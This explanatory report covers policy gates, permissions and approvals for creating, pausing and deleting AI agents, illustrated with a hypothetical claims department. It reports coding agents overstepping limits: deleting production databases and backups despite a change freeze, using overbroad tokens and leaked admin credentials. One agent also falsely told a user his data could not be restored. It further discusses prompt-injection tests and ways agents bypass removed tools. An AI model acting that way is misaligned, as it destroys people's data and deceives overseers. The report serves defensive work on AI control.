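| Running | Paused | Orchestrator, decision rule or manager | At least eight agents stay running, unless a manager asks |
| Paused | Running | Manager | Free place |
| Running or paused | Retired | Decision rule or manager | Score below 70, or a manager's signature; open claims reassigned |
| Retired | Running | Manager | Free place, and a pass on the current test |
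| Retired | Deleted | Two managers | 30 days since retirement, no protection flag |

No row leads directly from running to deleted, so if a faulty rule or a mistaken manager ends the wrong agent, that agent is only retired, and the company has 30 days to notice the mistake. Deletion requires the most approvals because no row leads out of that state.

The orchestrator may pause an agent but not restart one, because restarting an agent could undo a manager's decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar rule. Claude can send a message to resume a subagent that it stopped itself. If a person stopped the subagent, according to Anthropic, the software rejects the message and returns a notice that the subagent was cancelled. The software therefore has to record who stopped each subagent as well as whether it is running.

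*AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. It also recommends written criteria and named approvers for each move between stages. These stages describe a kind of agent over months, while the table above describes one running agent from hour to hour. The company could use both. For instance, the gate might allow only one flood-claims agent to run while that kind of agent is in the pilot stage.

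AWS also recommends a registry that records each agent's owner, state and dependencies, and lists failing to update it once the agent is live as a common mistake. This mistake is serious for a policy gate, which relies on the registry. If the registry lists agent 9 as retired while the agent is still running, the gate will count a free place that does not exist. Software should regularly compare the registry with the cloud provider's list of running programs and report any difference.

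### Creating agents

An allow-list names the types of agent that a caller may start. In Claude Code, if a developer lists "worker" and "researcher", the main agent can't start any other type. However, Anthropic states that the list works only for the main agent. If a subagent can start other agents, Claude Code ignores any list of types in that subagent's definition. To restrict every layer, a company has to stop subagents from starting other agents or check their requests in an outside gate.

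Quotas limit how far the permitted types can be scaled. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* describes caps on the number of objects in one section of a cluster and on the total resources they use. The claims department needs both kinds of cap, because ten agents reading long medical files can cost more than sixteen writing short letters.

Subagents that start their own subagents need a further limit, because the numbers multiply. If each agent may have b subagents at once and the tree may be d layers deep, the total is:

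N = b + b² + … + b^d

According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the open-source agent program allows five active subagents per agent and five layers by default. This would permit 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents. With two layers the total would be 30, so reducing the depth lowers the total far more than slightly reducing the number per agent.

OpenClaw also limits how many subagents can execute at once to eight, but its documentation has described this cap in two ways. In one description the cap is global, so no more than eight of the 3,905 could execute at the same time. In the other, it applies separately to each agent that starts subagents, so it would have no effect at the default settings, which allow each agent at most five. A company should test which description fits its version before relying on the cap.

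By default, Anthropic's Claude Code allows subagents to be nested three layers deep and 20 to run at once. If Claude requests a twenty-first, the software returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Claude Code doesn't limit the total over a session, so if each subagent finished in a minute and a new one took its place, 1,200 could run in an hour. It also doesn't check the limit when a finished subagent is resumed, so more than 20 can run at once. A budget for the whole session would cover both cases.

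OpenAI has changed the limits on subagents in Codex, its coding agent. *Subagents*, an earlier guide, gives a default of one layer and six open agents. It advises against raising the depth without a specific need, because a broad instruction to delegate could then repeat at each layer and use up time and money. At that time, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Later documentation no longer lists a depth setting, but users can still cap the number of open agents or turn the feature off. Instructions in a project's files can now also lead Codex to start subagents. The remaining cap is therefore more important, because users have slightly less direct control over when agents are created.

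Copying an agent is a form of creation and should count towards the same limits. Claude Code has a command that creates a new subagent, called a fork, with a copy of the whole conversation so far and the same tools. A fork cannot create further forks, so copies do not multiply.

### Ending agents on time

An agent can also keep running after it is no longer needed. An expiry time stops it unless someone renews it, so nobody has to remember to shut it down. The lifecycle service should enforce the expiry time, because an agent that has stopped responding can't shut itself down.

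Bernstein's *ADR-001* (2026), a design proposal for software that coordinates coding agents, describes a project in which one of twelve agents was a manager that had to keep the others supplied with work. The twelve completed at least 737 tasks in about 47 hours, but the manager regularly stopped working while its session stayed open, despite long instructions not to, and the other agents ran out of tasks. One of them posted 283 messages, most of them complaints about having no work, and produced no code.

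Bernstein proposes replacing the manager with ordinary code. The code would give each new agent one to three related tasks and let it exit when they were done. It would stop any agent still running after a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, and return its unfinished tasks to the queue. The target was at least two tasks per agent per hour, but the proposal reports no trial of the new design. The figures come from one project's own records, and part of the trouble came from how the agents waited for new tasks. The case is still a reasonable argument for a scheduler written in code, because handing out the next task from a queue needs little judgement.

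When an agent expires, the agents it started also have to expire. In OpenClaw, stopping an agent stops all its descendants. If a user resets a conversation and some of its subagents can't be cancelled, OpenClaw reports a failure and does not clear the conversation, so the user still has a record of what is running.

### Scaling by formula

The number of agents is the easiest lifecycle decision to put into code, because Kubernetes already does it for ordinary programs. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives this rule:

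desired copies = ceil(current copies × current load / target load)

"Ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. If four copies are running at 90% load and the target is 60%, the rule gives 4 × 90 / 60 = 6 copies, but with a cap of five, the system runs only five.

Spreading the same work over five copies puts each at 72%. The rule again gives 5 × 72 / 60 = 6, and the cap holds the number at five. The department is now permanently above its target, so a person should learn of this and decide whether to raise the cap. The orchestrator could report the problem but could not change the cap.

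Kubernetes repeats the calculation every 15 seconds by default, so small changes in load could make it start and stop copies constantly. It therefore does nothing while the load is within 10% of the target (here, between 54% and 66%). Before removing copies, it also uses the highest number it calculated in the past five minutes. It adds copies much faster. By default it can double their number every 15 seconds, so without a cap, a faulty load figure could turn four copies into 64 in about a minute.

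Kubernetes also won't remove copies when one of several load measures is unavailable, though it may still add them based on the others. This suits a website, where customers can't load the page if there are too few copies. Extra agents in the claims department spend money and send letters, so the department might prefer to add none without complete data and let the existing ones continue.

The formula takes discretion away from the orchestrator only if the orchestrator can't control the load figure. Processor load is a poor measure for agents that spend much of their time waiting for a supplier's model to reply, so the company would probably count the claims in the queue instead. If the orchestrator could split one claim into ten queue entries, it could still decide how many agents run, so the count should come from the system that receives claims from customers.

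The formula also gives only the number of agents to remove, not which ones. This hardly matters for identical copies of a program. But agent 4 may have forty open claims and months of notes, while an agent started yesterday has neither, so the company needs a fixed rule for choosing, such as removing the agent with the fewest open claims. It also needs a minimum number of agents, because otherwise scaling down to zero could end every agent without anyone having requested a deletion. Kubernetes' *HorizontalPodAutoscaler Walkthrough* sets a minimum of one copy and a maximum of ten.

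### Protecting against deletion

A protection flag makes the gate refuse to delete something while the flag is set. Sometimes the system can apply this protection automatically. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, lets companies create their own evaluators. According to AWS's *Delete evaluator*, a request to delete one returns an error while any active evaluation uses it. For the claims department, this would prevent a particularly damaging accident in which someone deletes the evaluator and the weekly scoring stops.

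Anyone who can both edit the evaluation settings and delete models can get around this protection by detaching the evaluator before deleting it. The company should therefore give these two permissions to different accounts, neither of which an agent can use.

A person who deletes an evaluator through AgentCore's website also has to type "confirm", which protects against a careless click. The AWS code examples delete an evaluator with a single command, without this step, and agents mostly work through programs. The check on whether the evaluator is in use applies to both routes, so it is more useful for agents.

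Some tasks also have to be finished before an agent is deleted. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* describes markers that hold an object in a "terminating" state until the system has completed certain tasks. For a claims agent, these might be handing over open claims, saving the records and withdrawing its credentials. Kubernetes removes the object only when all the markers are gone. A finalizer only delays the deletion, and nobody reviews whether it should happen. A Kubernetes guide to deletion (2021) shows that a user who can edit the object can remove the markers by hand, and the deletion then goes through at once. This helps when a clean-up task is stuck, but it also means that finalizers can't protect an object from an account with permission to edit them.

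Waiting periods and approvals let people review a deletion before it happens. During the 30 days between retirement and deletion, a customer may appeal one of the agent's decisions, or a manager may find that its scores were wrong. Two managers then have to approve the same request. If one of them approves the deletion of agent 7 and someone later changes the request to agent 4, the approval must lapse. Backups should be under a different account from the one that deletes agents, since a single mistake could otherwise destroy both an agent and its backup.

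For emergencies, AWS recommends a switch that immediately withdraws an agent's permissions and halts its work. The switch is compatible with the waiting period because it prevents the agent from doing further harm while keeping its records intact.

### Updating agents

An update can change an agent as much as replacing it would. If the evaluator rewrites agent 7's instructions, the agent may behave quite differently under the same name. The company can prevent unapproved changes with digital signatures. Once a version passes a fixed test, the testing system signs it with a secret key. The lifecycle service verifies the signature before installing the version, and any later change to the text makes the signature invalid. Agents don't have the key, so they can propose new versions but can't install them.

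The signature has to cover everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the choice of model. In Claude Code, a developer can specify a subagent's model by its full name, which fixes the version, or by a general name such as "opus". If Anthropic points the general name at a newer version, the model changes but the signed files don't, so the signature would still be valid.

Claude Code also watches the folders that contain subagent definitions, and within seconds of a change to a file, new subagents of that type use the updated version. Anthropic presents this as a convenience for developers, who can ask Claude to write the file. In the claims department, it would let any agent with permission to write to the folder update other agents. Administrators can avoid this by placing definitions in a managed folder, because these override any others with the same name.

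If the new version does badly, the company can roll back to the previous signed version. This restores the instructions but may not restore the agent's behaviour, because a Claude Code subagent can keep a folder of notes between conversations. Each time the subagent starts, the software adds the first part of its main notes file to the instructions. If agent 7 noted a wrong rule about flood cover while running on the bad version, the restored version would read the same note. The company has to save the notes with each version and restore both together. It also has to review the letters sent in the meantime, since rolling back doesn't undo them.

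### Why reversible actions need looser rules

Reviewing takes time, so the company shouldn't require the same number of reviews for every action. A calculation with invented figures shows how many are worth having. Suppose 2% of requests are mistaken, each review costs $15 of a manager's time, and each reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes that remain.

| Mistaken action | Cost of the mistake | Average loss per request | First review saves | Second review saves | Third review saves |
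|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $40 | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.13 | $0.03 |
| Deletion with a backup | $1,500 | $30 | $24 | $4.80 | $0.96 |
| Deletion without a backup | $20,000 | $400 | $320 | $64 | $12.80 |

A pause isn't worth reviewing. A deletion the company can undo justifies one review, and a permanent deletion justifies two. The calculation assumes that the second manager doesn't simply repeat the first one's mistakes. If both rely on the same incorrect score, the second review is worth much less.

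The table also shows that a backup can replace an approval. In November 2025, Anthropic took a comparable step with its own models by committing to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model therefore takes it out of service without destroying it. The commitment doesn't guarantee that customers will be able to use a retired model again, but it keeps that option open.

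The claims department can preserve less, because its agents run on models that belong to suppliers. It can keep an agent's instructions, notes, settings and records, but not the model itself, so its backup of agent 4 is complete only while the supplier offers the same model. If the supplier withdraws that model, the restored agent may behave differently. The company may also have to delete customers' data from the notes after a certain time, so it can't postpone every deletion indefinitely.

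Whether an action is reversible also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. The company can stop a newly created agent in a second, but if the agent has already sent 300 wrong letters, stopping it doesn't undo them. Creation is easy to reverse only when the new agent starts with few permissions and a short expiry time. A pause also has permanent effects if it lasts beyond the legal deadline for a claim. The gate could therefore let the orchestrator pause an agent without approval, but alert a manager if the pause lasts more than a day.

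### Where the constraint sits

The same limit can sit in several places, and each leaves the model a different amount of discretion.

| Where the constraint sits | Example | What the model still decides | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Start no more than three subagents" | Whether the rule applies, and what counts as a subagent | Anything else in the model's input |
| The agent's software | A limit of 20 running subagents | How many to start below the limit, and when | Access to the settings, or a route that skips the check |
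| Tool interface | A tool that only creates listed types | Which listed type to request | Another tool with the same effect |
| Cloud permissions | An account that cannot start or stop agents | What to request from the gate | Shared credentials |

Constraints in the agent's software are easy to set up, but errors in the setup can go unnoticed. Claude Code silently ignores a setting whose name it doesn't recognise, so if a developer misspells the setting that forbids certain tools, the subagent keeps those tools. Anthropic also describes a small program that backs up a rule in the prompt by blocking commands that would change a database. On Mac and Linux computers, it blocks nothing if the developer forgets to mark it as executable. Following Saltzer and Schroeder, the developer could instead list the tools that the subagent may use, so that a misspelled name would leave it with too few tools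 rather than too many. Either way, the company should test each constraint by having an agent attempt the forbidden action.

A model may also have another way to do what a removed tool did. One of Anthropic's examples is a code-review subagent that has no file-editing tools but can still change files by running general commands. Similarly, an orchestrator without a delete tool could still delete agents if it could run commands under an account with permission to delete them. If cloud permissions deny the account that action, the provider refuses it whichever tool the request came from.

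Cloud permissions can distinguish agents only if they have different credentials. In OpenAI's service for building agents, subagents inherit the credentials of tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. If the orchestrator submits lifecycle requests through such a tool, the gate can't use the credential to tell the orchestrator from its subagents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* also states, however, that subagents cannot use function tools, which the developer's own program runs. If a company built its request form as a function tool, only the orchestrator could use it.

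The orchestrator still has choices even with every constraint in place. HexDocs' *Subagents*, a guide to a third-party library for Codex, describes a setup in which the model chooses how many subagents to start and which type, while ordinary settings set the maximum number. In the claims department, the orchestrator would still decide whether 140 flood claims need a specialist, which claims to give it and whether to request a second one. It could get any of these decisions wrong, but the damage would be limited to a few unnecessary agents that stop after eight hours.

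## Do coded constraints hold, and where do they fail?

A stronger model may break rules less often, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that a policy gate is guaranteed to block a known forbidden action whenever the rule applies.

As with Anderson's reference monitor, the guarantee holds only if every route to the action passes through the gate and the agents can't alter the gate. The rule must also match what the company intended, and software that works perfectly can still fail this condition. For instance, a rule against deleting agent 4 doesn't stop the orchestrator from pausing it for a year. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that checks agents' tools against coded rules, therefore treats its rules as a specification that a computer can execute, not as proof that the policy is complete.

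### Tests of rules enforced outside the model

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, when a robot is about to pour a liquid, one rule stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

An agent controlling a robotic arm carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in each of ten categories without the rules, and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules probably blocked some harmless work too. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

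The researchers also gave a coding agent 750 instructions to write risky programs. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The researchers found that the 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Excluding these raises the share to 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. The rules referred flagged programs to a person, a role the researchers filled themselves, rather than stopping them automatically.

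The researchers had also written the rules by hand from the test's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show how well rules work against known dangers. Deleting sensitive files might have been the category most relevant to lifecycle actions, but the agent declined all 30 of those instructions, so the rule was never needed. The rules flagged all 19 programs in the category of risky process management, which concerns running programs, and the researchers let none through.

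Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested rules that change with the task. A policy lists the tools an agent may use and the permitted inputs, and the software blocks everything else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

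A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change needs approval. In the claims department, a policy might let the orchestrator create flood-claims agents for up to eight hours. A change to four hours would take effect immediately, while a change to twelve would wait for a manager. Between approvals, the orchestrator's permissions could only shrink.

The main test used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second set of tasks, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the first AgentDojo policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the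 changes were expansions, so this review would take little time.

Shi and colleagues also applied one policy to a whole multi-agent system, made up of a coordinator and six specialist subagents. The policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the system completed about as many tasks as before.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also controls how information affects an agent's actions. It derives the plan for a task from the user's request, so text the agent reads later can't change the plan. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and checks those labels when the agent calls a tool. In the claims department, such a check could refuse a request to retire agent 4 if the agent's number came from a customer's letter, even if the same request would be valid if it came from the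 decision rule. Shi and colleagues, who propose an alternative system, say that CaMeL affects task completion and requires changes to the agent's internal design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and that Python's flexibility makes them hard to analyse in advance.

### How much of the protection comes from the rules?

A low rate of successful attacks may be partly due to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded before Shi and colleagues added any defence. Progent reduced this to 0.5%, but a company that saw only the 0.5% could credit Progent's rules with protection that came mostly from the model.

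*Sapien* (2026) proposes a stricter test that removes the model's contribution. The test treats the agent as already under an attacker's control and checks whether the policy allows any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. It also treats any policy check that relies on a language model as passed.

Newer tests also show that rules can help agents complete their tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into gates. The share of data-changing tool calls that broke a policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in one set of results and from 30.8% to 6.9% in another. Task success rose in the domain where such violations damaged the data used for scoring. *Reason Less, Verify More* explains why this can happen. If a tool accepts a forbidden change, the agent gets no error message and carries on, whereas a refusal gives it a chance to correct itself.

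According to *Reason Less, Verify More*, gates help only under three conditions. Software must be able to tell from the system's state whether an action breaks the rule, as it can by checking for a score below 70. The tool must otherwise allow the action, and the agent's tasks must lead it to try the action.

Counting only completed attacks also leaves out some harmful actions. In three other parts of AgentDojo, with 805 attack cases per model, the NOMOS researchers recorded one completed attack with one model and two with another. In nine further cases with the second model, the agent carried out deletions that the attacker had ordered, but the attack as a whole failed. In the claims department, each of those deletions could have removed an agent.

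### What carries over to lifecycle actions?

None of these experiments tested whether a coded constraint stops an agent from wrongly creating, copying or deleting other agents, and there does not yet seem to be a published test of this. One experiment in *MAS-Lab* (2026) is titled "Lifecycle Control", but the title refers to points within an agent's run. In that experiment, fixed checks took about 1.4 milliseconds each, and when one agent in a group of four met a planted fault, the other three took the same steps as they did without the checks.

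Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, come closest to a lifecycle test. They registered six agents with Amazon's AgentCore and moved them through states from draft to retired. To leave the draft state, an agent had to score at least 0.90 for correctness and 0.70 for helpfulness, among other requirements. A person then had to approve it before it went into full use. Four agents reached full use. The researchers held back the other two, which ran on Amazon's Nova Pro model and scored only 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations.

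The demonstration showed that the parts work together, but no agent tried to avoid the rules, the researchers only simulated a demotion, and they changed dates by hand to check that the registry would flag agents overdue for evaluation. Their results list one agent as passing with a correctness score of 0.80, although the stated minimum was 0.90. Either the table contains an error or the software applied a different rule from the one in the paper. A company should therefore test a gate with scores just above and just below each threshold before relying on it.

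The experiments on tool use still give some reason to expect gates to work for lifecycle actions. A request to retire an agent, like a request to send a payment, has a name and fixed fields that software can compare with a rule. However, most rules in these tests judge one action at a time, and a series of permitted lifecycle actions can together produce a result nobody would have approved.

The claims department could look for such combinations with the test from *Sapien*, by assuming that the orchestrator always makes the worst request the gate allows. Under the rules described earlier, the orchestrator can't retire or delete an agent that has been in service. But it can start agents while fewer than sixteen are running, and pause them as long as eight keep running. Starting with twelve agents, it could start four new ones, pause eight of the originals, start four more and pause the remaining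 originals. Eight new agents would then be handling all the claims, without any request having broken a rule. A daily limit on pauses would prevent this. Because the gate has few states and few permitted changes, a program could search every possible sequence before the company puts the gate into service.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it that a freeze on changes was in force. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database.

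Separating the development and production databases would have prevented the loss, because an agent whose credentials work only for the development database can't delete the production one. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that Replit had begun to introduce this separation "to prevent this categorically". Enforcing the freeze by withdrawing the agent's write permission would also have worked.

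*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a February 2026 case at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. A coding agent was moving the organisation's systems and ran a command that removes all the infrastructure listed in a file. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the live database along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy they held internally. A protection flag on the database would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent's account could not remove the flag. Backups in a separate account would have let the organisation restore the data itself.

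The third case happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single request to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent had been working in a test environment. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token with far broader permissions than its purpose required, that Railway asked for no confirmation, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

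A token limited to its purpose would have stopped this deletion. A confirmation step would have helped only if a person had to confirm, since the agent could otherwise have confirmed its own mistake. Separate backups would have limited the loss to the most recent changes.

Accounts of the outcome differ. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that PocketOS had a usable backup from three months earlier and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Kaya and colleagues write that Railway recovered the data from its own backups and has since changed its service to delay deletions. Both may be right if Railway recovered the data after PocketOS had begun rebuilding.

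These cases became known because the losses were dramatic and the people affected described them publicly, so they can't show how often agents cause such damage. But they are evidence that a company can't rely on an agent's instructions to protect its data. Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases the data was recovered through systems the agent could not reach.

### A permitted action with the same effect

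Kaya and colleagues also tested how much permissions limit this kind of damage. They gave small open-weight models tasks such as clearing out test data or freeing disk space in nine database systems. In some trials, the models had the default permissions of a standard installation. In others, they had restricted permissions, mostly based on the database makers' advice. In most of the systems, the restricted permissions let the models change individual records but not remove whole tables or databases.

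With standard permissions in the Valkey database system, agents permanently destroyed original records in 11.1% of trials. Restricted permissions reduced this to zero because they blocked the commands that empty a whole database, which had caused nearly all the losses. In PostgreSQL, the rate was 4.9% under both sets of permissions. Most of those losses came from commands that the restricted permissions still allowed because ordinary applications need to delete records. On simple tasks with no hidden danger, restricted permissions lowered the success rate by at most nine percentage points, though in three of the systems agents already succeeded too rarely under standard permissions for a drop to show.

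When asked to free disk space, agents that could not remove or empty a whole table sometimes deleted records from it instead, in 6 of 36 matched trials in PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 in MySQL. A constraint on a command is therefore weaker than a constraint on its result, such as an hourly limit on deleted records, which would apply whatever command the agent used. Similarly, the claims department could limit how many agents leave service in a day, whether they are paused, retired or replaced.

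In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents used an administrator's credential that the researchers had left in the data. Rules about an agent's own account don't apply when it uses another account's credential, so credentials have to be kept out of everything the agents can read.

In a separate experiment without models, the researchers used a script to run 22 common mistakes on four database systems, and compared restricted permissions with a list of blocked commands. Neither defence helped, alone or combined, when a command meant for the test data ran on the live data, because the same account had permission to change both. Separating the test data from the live data, as Replit did, deals with this.

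Without any preparation, most of the mistakes in the library caused permanent loss. The minimum backup that each database maker recommends restored all the protected records, but the researchers had made the backup just before the mistake, which is close to a best case. In two systems, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created. Similarly, restoring agent 4 from a backup would not stop any agents that the orchestrator had wrongly started, so the company would have to look for those separately.

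The study's evidence on individual systems is limited. Each had only about a dozen independent tasks, and no system's difference in lost original records was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for this. They also added the lost-records measure after seeing the first results. The pattern is still plausible, because the losses disappeared only where the permissions ruled out the harmful command. Similarly, in the NOMOS banking tests, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but money still went to the wrong payee within the rules in 2.8% of cases with one model and 7.9% with another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) likewise claims that most of the harm that remains with a sound gate comes from actions the policy permits.

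### Rules that a model wrote and nobody checked

Because writing rules by hand takes time, developers may ask a language model to do it. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules from a description of the agent and, in most cases, some examples. Its rules caught 87.3% of the risky programs in new cases, but some treated only the files named in the examples as sensitive and missed similar ones. In driving tests, o1's rules always kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios, while the researchers' rules did so in all eight. One o1 rule, meant to slow the car in fog or rain, applied only to the fast lane.

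The model also wrote rules that were too strict. One banned the robot from pouring anything, so it could not have watered a plant. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field tests that developers switch the protection off when overly narrow policies make agents much less useful.

Progent's solver can prove that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but if the old policy was too broad, the new one may be too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

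*NOMOS* recommends a static verifier, a program that checks the rules a model writes before other software runs them. For example, a manager might ask a model to write a rule that nobody may retire an agent while it is handling an urgent claim. If the model's code looks for claims labelled "urgent" but the claims system labels them "priority 1", the code will run without an error but never protect any agent. A verifier could catch this by checking that every label in the rule exists in the claims system.

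It could not determine whether the manager would count a "priority 2" claim as urgent. To catch mistakes of meaning, the company needs test cases with known right answers, and *ToolGuardian* recommends that someone independent write some of them. The database study shows why independence matters. Its stronger list of blocked commands stopped every scripted mistake in which one command changed a whole table, but the same people wrote both the list and the mistakes in the same week.

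### Correct code with a biased score

Even a complete and correctly written rule can keep the wrong agent if the evaluator favours it. Suppose an agent's work deserves a 67, so the company should retire it under the threshold of 70. Scores vary at random from one review to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance that a fair evaluator gives a score below 70 is

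Φ((70 − 67) / 5) = Φ(0.6) ≈ 73%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. If the evaluator adds 5 points because it favours the agent's writing, the average score rises to 72 and the chance of retirement becomes

Φ((70 − 72) / 5) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 34%

The company might average nine reviews to make the decision more reliable. If the random errors are independent, this reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 5/√9, or about 1.7. The table shows the chance of retirement with each method.

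| Score the work deserves | One review, fair evaluator | One review, 5 points added | Average of nine, fair evaluator | Average of nine, 5 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 95% | 73% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 67 | 73% | 34% | 96% | 12% |
| 69 | 58% | 21% | 73% | 1% |
| 74 | 21% | 4% | 1% | nearly 0% |

With a fair evaluator, averaging reviews makes it much less likely that a good agent is retired by mistake. An agent that deserves a 74 has a 21% chance of losing its place after one review, but only a 1% chance after nine. Averaging doesn't remove bias, however, so with an evaluator biased in favor of a weak agent, it lowers that agent's chance of retirement from 34% to 12%.

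Over time, this would also change which models the department uses. Suppose all twelve agents deserve a 67, but six run on a model that the evaluator scores 5 points higher. After one review, about four of those six would remain on average, compared with fewer than two of the others. If the company copied the remaining agents to fill the vacancies, most of its agents would run on the favoured model, although their work was no better. This shift would not show in the gate's log, because every decision there would follow the rule.

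## What is lost when agents have less autonomy?

After a severe storm, the claims department may need twenty agents when its policy gate allows sixteen. The orchestrator is right to request a seventeenth, but the gate blocks the request and some claims miss their deadline. Other restrictions only delay the work, as when a request waits for a manager who is at lunch. Approvals also take up managers' attention, and a manager who answers sixty requests a day probably reads the last one less carefully than the first. A rule can also be too crude for the case, so that a good agent loses its place because of one unlucky score. These four problems need separate attention because reducing one can worsen another.

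### Refusals and delays

In earlier tests of coded rules, agents usually completed almost as many ordinary tasks as they did without the rules. But even a low rate of wrong refusals adds up over a long task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a model, instead of the user, checks the coding agent's riskier actions. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If a task takes 200 actions, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong refusal, the chance of at least one is

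1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

If every refusal ended the task, more than half of such tasks would fail. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way, so it usually needs only one retry after a wrong refusal. The software involves the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

The claims department's gate could likewise return the limit of sixteen agents to the orchestrator, which could then put the most urgent claims first. This doesn't help if the refused action was the only one that would have worked. For example, if sixteen agents can't clear the urgent claims before a legal deadline, somebody has to raise the limit.

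Delay depends on how often an agent has to stop and how long people take to answer. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and command, so, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. If the orchestrator needs ten approvals, one after another, and a manager takes 12 minutes on average to answer each, the approvals add two hours, even if each takes only seconds to read. If it can submit all ten at the start, the wait falls to about 12 minutes.

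### How carefully do people review requests?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they see a whole approach rather than a single command.

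Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The study compared auto mode with people who click through requests, and Anthropic's own engineers say that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Auto mode also uses one Claude model to judge another's actions, which saves human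 attention but raises the same doubts about independence as any evaluator from the same family.

Independent researchers have found similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People may overstate their care, so the true figures could be worse.

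In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group had to decide whether to approve every action, and approved 40% of those seven. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. This group approved 46% of the seven.

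A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because it covers only actions that participants had chosen to decide case by case. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that approved everything individually. Participants had nothing real at stake. Still, letting them write the rules gave them no extra protection, mainly because they left most decisions to be made case by case.

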